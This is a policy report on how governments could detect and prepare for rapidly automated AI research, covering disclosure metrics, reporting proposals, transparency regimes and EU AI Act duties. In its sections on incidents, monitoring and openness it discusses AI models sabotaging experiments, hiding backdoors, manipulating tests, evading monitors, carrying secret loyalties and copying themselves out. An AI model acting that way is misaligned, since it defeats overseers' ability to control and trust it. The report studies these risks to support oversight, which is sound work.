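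The word "radical" refers to how much they would spend. They think governments should put almost unlimited money and effort into measures that don't hold back innovation, even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing. Their list includes confidential reports to the government, public transparency rules, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, and a reserve corps of outside experts officials could call on in an emergency. This argument supports a large budget, but it doesn't help much in choosing what to do first, and governments would still have to choose because skilled staff and the attention of senior officials would be scarce however much money was available.

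Giving an agency more capacity to regulate might tempt it to regulate too much. Winter and Bullock accept this risk and want elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They also point out that most of their measures provide only information and staff. They left out wider emergency powers because a government could abuse them.

Their advice to hold off on regulation until the need is clear would be hard to follow in a fast takeoff, when the evidence might become clear only a few months before the danger. As a partial answer, they suggest that legislators pass rules in advance that take effect only if a specified trigger occurs. In the lead-time example, this would remove drafting and voting from the 9 months, leaving only the time needed to carry out the rule.

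The CNAS report divides preparation into three capacities. *Situational awareness* means detecting new AI capabilities and understanding what they mean for national security. *Policy agility* means being able to change rules quickly as risks appear. *Incident response* means containing the damage from a serious AI incident and learning from it.

For situational awareness, officials need both disclosures from companies and staff who can interpret them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced models, had a budget of $10 million to $20 million in fiscal year 2025. Its British counterpart was due to get $88 million the following year. The best-paid AI evaluation job in the budget of CAISI's parent agency offered $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares for similar work. Egan and colleagues recommended giving CAISI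 $59.2 million a year.

For policy agility, they want a permanent group of national security officials to write playbooks before a crisis, setting out which legal powers apply to each danger and which decision-makers to inform. The group would also report to Congress every quarter. For incident response, they recommend regular exercises with companies and a review after each serious incident. Such plans need to be kept up to date, but the government went eight years without substantially revising the national plan for cyber incidents it published in 2016.

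Winter and Bullock want reporting requirements now, while Egan and colleagues would keep relying on voluntary cooperation and have a plan for mandatory reporting ready in case it fails. OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving CAISI early access to their models under voluntary agreements since 2024. But Egan and colleagues expected companies to have more to lose by cooperating over time, and noted that one developer's lawyers had reportedly advised it not to help the government test for weapons-related abilities. Waiting for voluntary cooperation to fail is risky because officials might not notice the failure, since a company that stopped sharing its most worrying results could look much like one that had none.

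### Plans A to D

How a government uses early sight of a takeoff depends on its goals. Marsh, a visiting fellow at the AI safety centre Constellation, describes four plans that people at the AI Futures Project use when they discuss strategy.

| Plan | Role of the US government | How AGI development proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reaches a strong agreement with China and others | Countries slow the takeoff and check that nobody is breaking the agreement |
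| B | Deeply involved, but without a strong international agreement | The US builds a lead of at least a year, sabotages uncooperative projects, and uses the lead for automated alignment research |
| C | Limited | One or more fairly careful companies gather computing power and try to buy time for alignment later |
| D | Very limited | Companies race, the leader is unconcerned about alignment, and a few of its employees work on the risks |

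Marsh prefers the plans in alphabetical order, with Plan A first, and thinks the risk of a takeover by AI or by a small group of people would be at most about half as high under Plan A as under Plan B. But Marsh considers Plan A the least likely and Plans C and D the most likely. These are judgements about situations nobody has faced, and the risk estimate doesn't come from a model.

On this view, visibility helps because officials who don't understand what companies are doing will leave the decisions to the companies, which leads to Plan C or D. But a government that recognizes the importance of AGI might choose Plan B and race harder, which Marsh thinks could lead to war or a dangerous concentration of power. Marsh therefore wants the government to prepare for an agreement while it learns about the technology.

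To build the government's understanding, Marsh proposes a joint select committee of House and Senate members. It would spend two years investigating what AI companies were doing and how the country should prepare for rapid progress, with its own expert staff and the power to demand testimony and confidential information. Existing committees are large and overburdened, and few of their members know much about AGI. A small committee could also handle classified material more easily and include people with different political views. Congress as a whole would still have to pass any law, so the committee would improve the government's understanding more than it would speed up its response.

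To prepare for an agreement, Marsh would start with a registry of every advanced AI chip's location and owner. American intelligence agencies could begin this work without China's cooperation, because large data centres are hard to hide. Marsh would also develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Companies could then keep serving customers during a pause, so they would have less reason to fight the agreement. The government would need to design and test the equipment, then train a few thousand installers and auditors, which it could not do in the weeks after an emergency call.

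### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic told the US government about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, before making anything like it generally available. Its Project Glasswing programme gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. That month, Winter and Bullock cited reports that the model had found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. They noted that releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

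Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use on June 9, so the selected organisations had about two months to find and fix flaws first. Because Anthropic chose who got access and when the restriction ended, the episode is better evidence of what a cautious company can do by delaying a release than of how officials could use an early warning.

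The case also shows why officials can't rely on past trends instead of seeing the models themselves. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, although the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Officials who had planned from the trend alone would have expected this ability too late.

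### The cryptographic weaknesses

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are keeping the exact dates of the discoveries secret, so outsiders can't tell how much time the government had.

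Officials could respond quickly because much of the work was already done. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break much of today's encryption, so the government had spent years preparing post-quantum standards that use different mathematics. A June 2026 executive order had set deadlines between 2030 and 2035 for adopting them. The new weaknesses don't affect those standards, so officials mainly had to tell people to adopt them sooner.

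On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move away from older encryption methods. Its guidance asked them to find and remove several of these methods, and suggested stronger versions of established methods as a stopgap for systems that couldn't yet change (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight large technology companies backed the call the same day. The NSA also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, whose chief technical officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). NIST, the agency that sets civilian encryption standards, was considering an earlier retirement date for older methods (Johnson, 2026, *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration*).

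Officials did less well at explaining the danger to the public. In a joint statement on December 2, the NSA and two other agencies revealed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" but didn't name the affected methods. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published separate research on the mathematics behind the new standards, and people confused it with the discoveries in the statement. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes specialists trying to work out from hints in the NSA's guidance which methods were vulnerable. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

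Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrency prices plunged and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. They described the December 5 statements, which the companies coordinated with the White House, as an effort to avoid a repeat. Some secrecy was reasonable, because naming the vulnerable methods would have told attackers where to look. But the secrecy also made it harder for organisations to decide which systems to fix first. The government had time to consult the companies about disclosure, but its message to the public was still confusing.

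Early notice also couldn't make the move to quantum-resistant encryption quick. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Soghoian warns that a rushed change costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concluded that readiness depends on being able to replace encryption methods quickly, rather than on trusting any one of them.

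Soghoian also asks whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. Only people with access to classified information could answer that. If the NSA had, the companies' reports gave the government a reason to act on something it already knew, and the country lost time it could have used for a slower and safer change.

The cryptography case was easier than a takeoff would be. The companies volunteered information about weaknesses in widely used systems, and didn't have to slow their research or reveal how quickly it was advancing. Officials also had a tested replacement to recommend. If officials learned that a company was about to hand its research to a system that might be misaligned, they would have no similar replacement ready, and the company could lose its lead if it waited.

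## What would need to be disclosed, and to whom?

Officials who wanted to see a takeoff coming would need figures that AI companies now keep mostly to themselves. Eight would be especially useful:

- the share of research that AI does
- how much this speeds up research
- how the company divides its computing power between research and customers
- how far its internal models are ahead of its released ones
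- how well it protects its models and methods
- how thoroughly people review AI-written work
- when it expects to cross its next capability threshold
- what has gone wrong

A ban or pause on recursive self-improvement has to specify which activities count. Ben Lorica, a technology writer sceptical of new regulation, saw no clear answer in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) to whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count, or letting an agent run experiments and pick the best results. A reporting requirement avoids part of this problem because companies can report the amount of each activity, but someone still has to define what they should count. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the metrics for recursive self-improvement did not yet exist in June. In March, Chan, Padarath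 and colleagues (2026) had proposed 14 candidate metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and rated how hard each would be to collect and how commercially sensitive it was.

### The share of research and the speed-up

Tests of coding and research skills give the earliest sign that AI could take over research. But they mostly cover software engineering, and a model that does well on tidy tasks may struggle with a real project. Staff surveys are easy to run but subjective. A company could also track with software how its researchers spend their time. If they move from writing code to instructing AI and checking its output, AI has probably taken over some of their work. Estimates of AI's share of research also depend heavily on how its involvement is defined. In Anthropic's figures for August 2026, AI "led" 26 percent of research work but at least collaborated on more than 90 percent.

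Company accounts offer a less subjective measure, the share of research spending that goes on computing:

capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending × 100

A company's capital share can rise even when AI is doing no more of the work. If a company spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, its capital share is 80 percent. If chip prices then rise by half, the computing bill goes up to $12 billion and the share to 86 percent. The number of researchers can also be misleading. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so a company might keep hiring until very late in the process.

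A large speed-up in one task can produce a small speed-up overall. Suppose a research project takes 10 hours, of which 5 are coding and 5 are choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 hours, and research goes 10 / 5.5 ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. A company that truthfully reported a tenfold gain in coding speed could therefore lead officials to greatly overestimate how much its research has sped up.

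The same arithmetic can make an acceleration hard to see. If AI does a share *p* of the work at *s* times human speed, and people do the rest at the old speed, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). The table uses *s* = 100.

| Share of the work done by AI | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Between the last two rows, AI's share rises by one percentage point and the speed of research doubles. Chan and colleagues warn of this case, in which one remaining human task, such as choosing the research direction, limits the speed of research until AI learns to do it. The formula leaves out chip shortages, which would reduce all of the larger speed-ups.

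A company can measure the speed-up more directly by giving the same research tasks to people with AI, people without it and AI alone. This is expensive because it takes up skilled researchers' time. A cheaper method is to track how much computing power the company needs each year to reach a fixed test score, but that figure doesn't show what caused the progress. A company that only bought more chips could look as though its AI had started inventing better methods, because some methods bring larger gains at larger scale. In one comparison that Chan and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger.

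Measurements of overall progress can also conflict. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares two from the summer of 2026. Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. Three months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled. Officials who saw only one of these sources could have been fairly confident in the wrong conclusion.

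### Computing power, internal models and security

AI companies already track their computing power closely to control costs. Officials should watch the ratio of internal use, meaning computing power spent running models for the company's own work, to customer use. If a company goes from 10 units of internal use and 40 of customer use to 20 and 80, it has grown but the ratio is the same. If it goes to 40 and 60 instead, it has probably started using AI much more in its own research. But the ratio also rises if customers leave, and it falls if the company finds a way to run its research models with less computing power. Companies may also classify the same job differently, so officials would need common definitions to compare them.

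A company can measure the gap between its internal and released models by running the same tests on the best of each. The tests must be hard enough that the two models don't both score near the maximum, which would hide the gap. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was already scoring near the maximum on all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability. A gap stated in months is easier to understand, but its size depends on the speed of progress. If progress is twice as fast as normal, a model four months ahead of the public version is ahead by eight months of normal progress.

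A company might also leave out a model that it already uses but considers unfinished. A formal step before wide internal use helps here. For example, OpenAI introduced a compulsory alignment test for its Astra model before broader internal deployment. Officials could count the gap from the date a model passes such a test.

For security, a company could report its level on the RAND scale and the results of attacks by hired testers. One rating isn't enough, because a company has to protect both its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its research methods. A thief has to copy the weights, which are enormous files, while a researcher can remember a training method and take it to another company. Testers may also fail to break in only because they weren't very good. Publishing the details would help real attackers, so security is one of the clearest cases for confidential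 disclosure.

### Human review, incidents and forecasts

The simplest measure of human review is the share of AI-written work that a person checks. Suppose AI produces 1,000 pieces of work a week, and reviewers check 200 of them for half an hour each, which takes 100 hours. If AI output rises to 10,000 pieces and the company keeps checking 20 percent without adding reviewer hours, reviewers have three minutes for each of the 2,000 pieces they check. The reported rate stays at 20 percent while the review becomes close to useless, so officials would need to know the hours spent on review as well as the rate.

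Chan and colleagues suggest going back to a random sample of AI-written code and analysis to see how many defects it contained, how serious they were and when someone found them. This tests whether review works, but it could miss mistakes that people rarely make and reviewers aren't used to looking for. The company could also list what its AI systems may do without human approval, such as starting a training run, although requiring approval achieves little if staff approve everything.

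Incidents include an AI sabotaging an experiment, hiding a backdoor in code or manipulating a test result. For each one, the company would record what happened, how it found out, how bad the damage was or could have been, and whether the model seemed to be pursuing a goal or had just misunderstood its instructions. A rising count may be good news if it comes from better monitoring. Suppose a company catches 5 sabotage attempts in one quarter, when its monitoring detects 25% of them, and 9 in the next, when it detects 75%. The estimated number of attempts has fallen from 5 / 0.25 = 20 to 9 / 0.75 = 12.

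A company can measure its catch rate by ordering a model to attempt sabotage in a controlled copy of its systems and recording how often the monitoring detects it. A model acting on its own goals might hide its behaviour better than one following orders, so the true number of attempts could be higher than the catch rate suggests. What gets disclosed also depends on how a reportable incident is defined. The Institute for Progress, the Washington think tank that published the report by Fist and colleagues, notes that neither California's nor New York's safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the escape of its models in July 2026.

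Most of these measures describe automation that has already happened, so forecasts are also worth collecting, even though they are less reliable. A company could give a probability and a range of dates for reaching its next threshold, and officials could later check how accurate the forecast was.

Forecasts are very sensitive to the assumed trend. If a company's AI can do software tasks that take a person 16 hours, and the threshold is 320 hours, or two working months, task length has to double about 4.3 times. At one doubling every 7 months, the trend IFP reports, the company would reach the threshold in 30 months. At one every 4 months, it would take 17. Companies also have reasons to move the forecast date, either earlier to impress investors or later to keep regulators away. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected full automation of AI research by 2028, while a simple model from METR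 had AI doing over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

### Quarterly reports to the government

*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, October 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, that would give the US government more information about AI's role in making new models. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law published in August, explains how such disclosure could work. It would apply to a company that had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and had trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a size that only the largest training runs reach.

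ARI models its reporting schedule on American financial regulation, under which listed companies report their results every quarter and announce major events within days. Under the blueprint, an AI company would file figures on automated research every quarter and report any material change within four business days of discovering it. The central figure is the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work in each of four broad categories of research activity. ARI prefers this measure because an examiner can check it against computing records. Companies' own estimates of how many researchers' work their AI is doing would only supplement it.

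Each filing would also state what share of autonomous work people examined, and assess human oversight against several conditions. People must be able to intervene before the company uses an AI's output, and must do so in practice. They need enough information to judge whether the system is safe. The volume of work must also be small enough for a supervisor to assess each action properly. Checking this last condition would expose the three-minute reviews in the earlier example.

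The filings would be confidential. The government would publish combined figures once a year, and companies would publish summaries only on safety, testing and oversight. A company would face penalties if it knowingly lied or failed to keep records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone. The people who know most about an acceleration work for the company, and without this protection its lawyers would have reason to discourage them from measuring it.

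The four-day rule is the most valuable part of the design in a takeoff, because a quarter is a long time when research is moving at several times its normal speed. A proposal in California would make reports on computing power monthly. But the four-day period starts only when the company discovers a material change, and regulators would have to define "material". The definition of autonomous work could also be a weak point. A company might lower its reported share of autonomous work by having an employee click "approve" at the end of each task, and officials would notice only if they compared the figure with the evidence on human review.

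### Public disclosure, mostly voluntary

Fist and colleagues wrote their recommendations after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. The recommendations also appeared on a blog, as Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Their disclosure list covers five kinds of information:

| Information | Examples | Should the law require it? |
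|---|---|---|
| General AI capabilities and the science of AI | Performance on long or messy tasks; how much progress comes from data, methods and computing power | No |
| Capabilities useful for AI research | Test results on coding, choosing experiments and managing research | No |
| The company's own use of AI in research | Staff numbers, division of computing power, frequency of human review, gap between internal and released models | No |
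| Risk management and incidents | Safety frameworks, what the company does to follow them, and failures | Yes |
| Model behaviour specifications | The document describing the values and rules a company trains its model to follow | Yes |

IFP wants most of this to be public. It argues that the leading American and Chinese companies probably know the general technical facts already, so publishing them would do little to change who is ahead. It also points out that AI companies used to publish much more, as when OpenAI described the design, training and data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020. IFP accepts that disclosing details of a company's own research has a commercial cost, but thinks the public interest is greater. It makes an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign companies don't yet have.

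The list is more detailed than ARI's, but almost all the indicators of a takeoff are in the voluntary rows. IFP hopes that employees and industry bodies will persuade companies to publish them, while acknowledging that companies now disclose most of this information in a limited way or not at all. A company that was pulling far ahead would have the strongest reason to withhold them, so the law would make it disclose its safety plan but not how quickly its research was moving. IFP also recommends a measure that would partly address this, which is for CAISI, the federal testing office, to place its own staff inside AI companies, where they could see unpublished projects.

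### Dean Ball's private verifiers

In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball doubted that officials could design good safety standards for automated research and preferred to let companies set their own for the time being. But Ball wanted someone to check that companies followed them. Ball compared AI companies' safety plans to the accounts Walmart would publish if it had no auditor, which investors would have little reason to believe. Within a day of an OpenAI release in February 2026, a watchdog group used X to accuse the company of breaking California's new safety law, and there was no trusted body to settle the dispute.

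Ball proposed private organisations, overseen by federal agencies, that would verify companies' claims about safety and security and report both publicly and privately. These organisations could also advise the government on what automated research meant for jobs, national security and competition among AI companies. The proposal might not need a new law, because insurers could make verification a condition of covering an AI company. Ball warned that high costs could keep new companies out, that the industry could capture its verifiers, and that verification could become box-ticking. Ball disclosed a small stake in an AI insurance start-up, and so has some personal interest in the idea.

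A verifier who checked a company only against its own claims could miss a takeoff if the company had said nothing about how much research its AI did. Ball's verifiers would be more useful alongside a reporting duty like ARI's, because they could then check the reported figures against the company's records.

Ball and ARI disagree about who should do the checking. Ball thinks private organisations could hire experts and use new technology more easily than government agencies, and the gap between CAISI's salaries and OpenAI's supports this. ARI points out that no healthy market for such verifiers exists yet and wants federal examiners to start the work. Private verifiers could take on more of it later, with protections against going easy on a client. Companies would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, no verifier could depend too heavily on one company, and the government would eventually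 choose one of the two verifiers for each area of risk. The government would always decide whether a company's safety plan was good enough.

### Officials, auditors, rivals or the public

The case for telling only officials is strongest for figures that would reveal a company's strategy. Chan and colleagues rate the division of computing power and AI's role in major decisions as highly sensitive, and recommend that governments collect both in confidence. They rate test scores and staff surveys as much less sensitive. Under a purely voluntary system, companies would therefore tend to disclose the figures they like to advertise and leave out some of the best evidence of a takeoff.

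They also suggest that governments could collect some figures as industry-wide totals, which would better protect individual companies. But totals could hide a takeoff in a single company. Suppose AI does 20 percent of the research at each of five companies, and then the share at one of them jumps to 80 percent. The average rises only to 32 percent, which could easily look like gradual progress everywhere. Officials would need each company's figure, even if they published only the average.

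Confidentiality also limits whom officials can ask for advice. If they can't share what they know, the only technical experts who have seen the evidence will be the company's own employees, who have an interest in what officials conclude. And if officials misread the figures or do nothing, nobody outside the government and the company will be able to point it out.

Outside auditors can examine raw records without publishing them. Chan and colleagues think auditors could catch companies that understate automation because they fear government intervention. Auditors could also run the same staff survey at every company to make the answers comparable. An annual audit would miss much of a fast takeoff, whereas the embedded evaluators in the Californian proposal would have continuing access. But an auditor who finds something alarming can only help if the contract or the law lets them report it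 to someone with the power to act.

Rival companies have the expertise to understand a technical disclosure, and they would gladly tell a regulator if a competitor was being reckless. But they might exaggerate, and they would all have an interest in playing down risks that could lead to rules for the whole industry. Giving them a competitor's training methods would also remove much of that competitor's lead. They would be better used to give a second opinion on a particular safety case than as the main recipients of information.

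Publishing information lets the most people check it for mistakes, including academics, journalists, legislators and judges, but it also informs foreign governments and anyone looking for a weakness. Giving different recipients different levels of detail avoids much of this conflict. For example, the public could learn that a company's AI attempted sabotage four times and that people caught it each time, while an auditor reads the logs and officials see which security controls failed.

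### Whistleblowers

All these arrangements rely on companies to keep honest records and hand them over. Whistleblowing gives officials a source of information that the company doesn't control. An employee might know that a safety test was a formality, that managers had left an internal model out of a report, or that research had sped up well before the company declared a material change.

For this to work, the employee needs protection against being fired or sued, and a secure way to reach someone who is allowed to see trade secrets and can investigate. Winter and Bullock say governments should set up secure channels and legal protection immediately. In ARI's blueprint, a whistleblower's report can lead to a special examination of the company, which lets officials check the claim against the records before they act on it. This also protects the company if the employee is mistaken. The wording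 of the protection matters because many signs of a takeoff don't involve anything illegal or obviously dangerous. IFP notes that California's law protects employees who reasonably believe that an activity creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. An employee who knows only that research is going three times as fast as the company has admitted might not be sure the law covers them.

Whistleblowing could also become less effective as a takeoff proceeds. When AI does more of the research, fewer people see it happening, and tighter security may limit each of them to a small part of it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, only about 200 employees know what Agent-2 can do. This is a good reason to require regular reports as well, and to set up whistleblowing channels while companies still employ thousands of researchers.

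### The four regimes in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's AI 2040 transparency plan of July 2026 goes much further. It is designed for Plan A, the agreement with China to slow the takeoff, under which each government would need to see how the other's data centres were using their chips. It compares four ways to provide at least that much visibility, and estimates how much progress in research methods would leak to secret projects under the first three.

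| Regime | What outsiders can see | Estimated leak of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all code, experiments and training runs, immediately | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that American and Chinese auditors have approved, with parts removed | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing except the finished models in use | 14% |
| Shutdown | No large-scale AI research takes place | None, because there are no new methods |

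In the most open regime, research would take place in special data centres that the companies still owned. Model weights and some of the training data would go into a database that no human could view directly. Nearly everything else, including code and the AI's written reasoning, would go into a second database that outsiders could query, and every answer would become public. Anyone could buy computing time in the data centres and experiment on unfinished models.

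To protect the weights, the plan limits data leaving the research centre to about 1 megabyte a second. At that speed, a thief using the whole connection would need about 23 days to copy a 2-terabyte model. A copy of everything sent would also appear in the public record. The limit doesn't cover the much faster link that carries finished models to the data centres serving customers, so that link would need its own protection.

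Under filtered transparency, researchers and auditors work inside a secure boundary but go home with what they remember, so the estimated leak is still 47 percent. Algorithmic security prevents this by keeping them on site and cutting off their communication with the outside world. A total shutdown needs only chip declarations and physical inspections, since there is no research to observe.

The AI Futures Project calls the percentages very rough and says its staff are not security experts, but the differences might matter. Suppose, for example, that legitimate research makes AI methods ten times as efficient, and a secret project obtains the stated share of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The secret project's methods would become 10^0.67 ≈ 4.7 times as efficient under total transparency, 3.0 times under filtered transparency and 1.4 times under algorithmic security. Choosing total over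 filtered transparency would help the secret project about as much as giving it 60 percent more chips. Choosing total transparency over algorithmic security would be like more than tripling its chips.

### Is near-total openness the best choice?

The project prefers total research transparency mainly because it worries more about bad decisions by governments and companies than about secret projects. If everyone could see the evidence behind a safety case, independent researchers could find its mistakes, and many more people could work on alignment using the best models. This is a strong argument against relying on a few officials and company employees, but a weaker one against filtered transparency. Critics of a safety case need the test results, the monitoring records and a good description of the model, but they may not need every detail of how to train it. Light redaction could preserve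 much of the benefit, as long as companies didn't control what the auditors removed.

Openness would also change companies' incentives. AI models now write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which helps people monitor them. A company might gain an advantage by developing a model that reasons in a form people can't read. If every competitor could copy the method immediately, the company would have less reason to develop it. But some advantage would remain while some datasets and training settings stayed hidden, and companies could shift their efforts to competing on those.

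Openness would also make it harder for a company or government to train secret loyalties into an AI, so that it served them while appearing to serve its users. The project says total transparency would basically eliminate this threat. That seems too strong, because someone could plant a loyalty in the training data, and part of the data would stay in the database that nobody could read. Inspectors would need a reliable way to search that database without reading it. A public record of the rest of the training process would still make such a plot much riskier than it is today.

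By the plan's own account, openness has drawbacks. If companies had to publish all the results of their safety research, they might avoid research that could embarrass them. The leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the plan, since it would give away the companies' main advantage and reveal American methods to China.

The choice depends most on whether there is a working agreement to slow down. The project's main protection against leaks is to limit how many new methods anyone develops, so that there is less to steal. If companies were still racing, they would keep developing new methods, and publishing them would speed up everyone who could use them, including any secret project with enough chips. Without a working agreement, the case is much stronger for publishing safety evidence and incidents but giving the details of training methods only to officials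 and independent auditors.

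## What does European law require?

The European Union already requires some of this planning and disclosure. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, obliges companies that offer the most advanced AI models in Europe to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models create. The Act states these duties in general terms, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how companies can meet them, including what to send to officials and by what date. The AI Office, part of the Commission (the EU's executive), enforces the rules.

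### How the Act and the Code fit together

Article 53 of the Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety, rights or society as a whole. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and it contains nearly everything relevant to a takeoff.

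Signing the Code is voluntary. It gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the Act, although following the Code is not conclusive proof. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do. When the AI Futures blog reviewed the Code in 2025, every leading American AGI company except Meta had said it would follow at least part of it, though xAI had agreed only to the safety and security chapter. The blog expected officials to examine companies outside the Code more closely. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026) that the AI Office now expects each provider to have signed or to be complying with all three chapters in another way.

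### Which models the rules cover

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of the model's weights and each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with 100 billion weights would reach the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵

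A training run at the European threshold costs at least millions of dollars, so the law leaves out academics and small start-ups. It still covers many companies well behind the leaders, and ARI's proposed threshold for American law is ten times higher. According to the AI Futures blog, the Commission has indicated that it will raise the European threshold as models grow.

A company can also try to persuade the AI Office that its model is behind the frontier and should be exempt. The Act doesn't cover models developed purely for research. The Code requires no security measures for a model that is less capable than some freely downloadable model, since a thief could download the better one instead. Small companies can file less detailed reports.

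### The planning duties

Each company writes a safety and security framework, the Code's version of the frontier safety frameworks that most leading companies already had. It reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works.

The framework must deal with four named risks, so a company can't leave out one that it finds inconvenient:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
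- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

In 2025, the AI Futures blog found that no company's policy covered all four of the risks the Code names. Automated AI research is not one of them, but the Code lists the ability to do it as a possible source of risk, and its definition of loss of control mentions AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI. A company therefore has to consider automated research but does not necessarily have to set a separate threshold for it.

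For each risk, the company writes scenarios that trace the steps leading to the harm, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. This should produce better plans, because a company that knows how a model could sabotage its successor also knows where to monitor for it. However, the estimates can be as loose as "moderate" or "critical", which would make them hard to check afterwards.

The company must then decide how much risk it will accept. For each of the four named risks, it sets measurable capability thresholds, called risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. This resembles Anthropic's former promise to define its next thresholds in advance. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not continue to develop, release or use the model until it has reduced the risk.

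A company has to include a safety margin when it decides whether its model has reached a tier. Suppose it sets a tier at 50 percent success on a test of month-long research tasks, and its model scores 40 percent. If the test might understate the model's ability by 5 points, and later improvements might add another 10, the company should plan for a score of 55 and treat the tier as reached. But the company chooses both the tier and the margin, so it could avoid reaching the tier by setting it at 60 percent.

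Both the company's own staff and outside evaluators must test the model. Outside testing gives the company a second opinion, and the AI Futures blog adds that it prepares the company for an emergency, because it will already know which experts to call and how to work with them. The evaluators need suitable access, which can include a version of the model with few safeguards. The Code suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most tests. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

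Finally, the company assigns responsibility for these risks to named parts of its management and gives them enough staff, money, information and computing power. One way to comply is to give oversight of the risks to a board committee and monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. This is meant to ensure that decisions involve someone who doesn't gain from a faster release.

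### The transparency duties

The main disclosure is the model report, which a company sends to the AI Office when it releases a model in Europe. The report explains why the company considers the risk acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It includes all the relevant test results, with at least five random examples of the model's answers from each test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. It also describes developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient design or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read.

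Officials receive the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public may get much less, because companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Forecasts are meant to give officials warning before a model exists. In its framework, the company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. Because the estimate is of when the company will have the model, the duty applies even if the company plans to keep the model internal. A forecast could be nearly a year old when officials read it, unless something had prompted the company to update its framework sooner.

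The company also reports its security goal, so officials can compare a model's abilities with the strength of its protection. At a minimum, the company must plan for insiders and for a criminal group roughly equivalent to ten experienced hackers with several months and €1 million. Insiders include AI models that might copy themselves or sabotage training. The AI Futures Project equates this minimum with level 3 on the RAND scale, one level below what Anthropic recommends for automated research.

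Incident reports should reveal dangers that officials might otherwise miss. For example, officials would notice a power cut but might not know that an AI model had helped to cause it. The time limit for reporting starts when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
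| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
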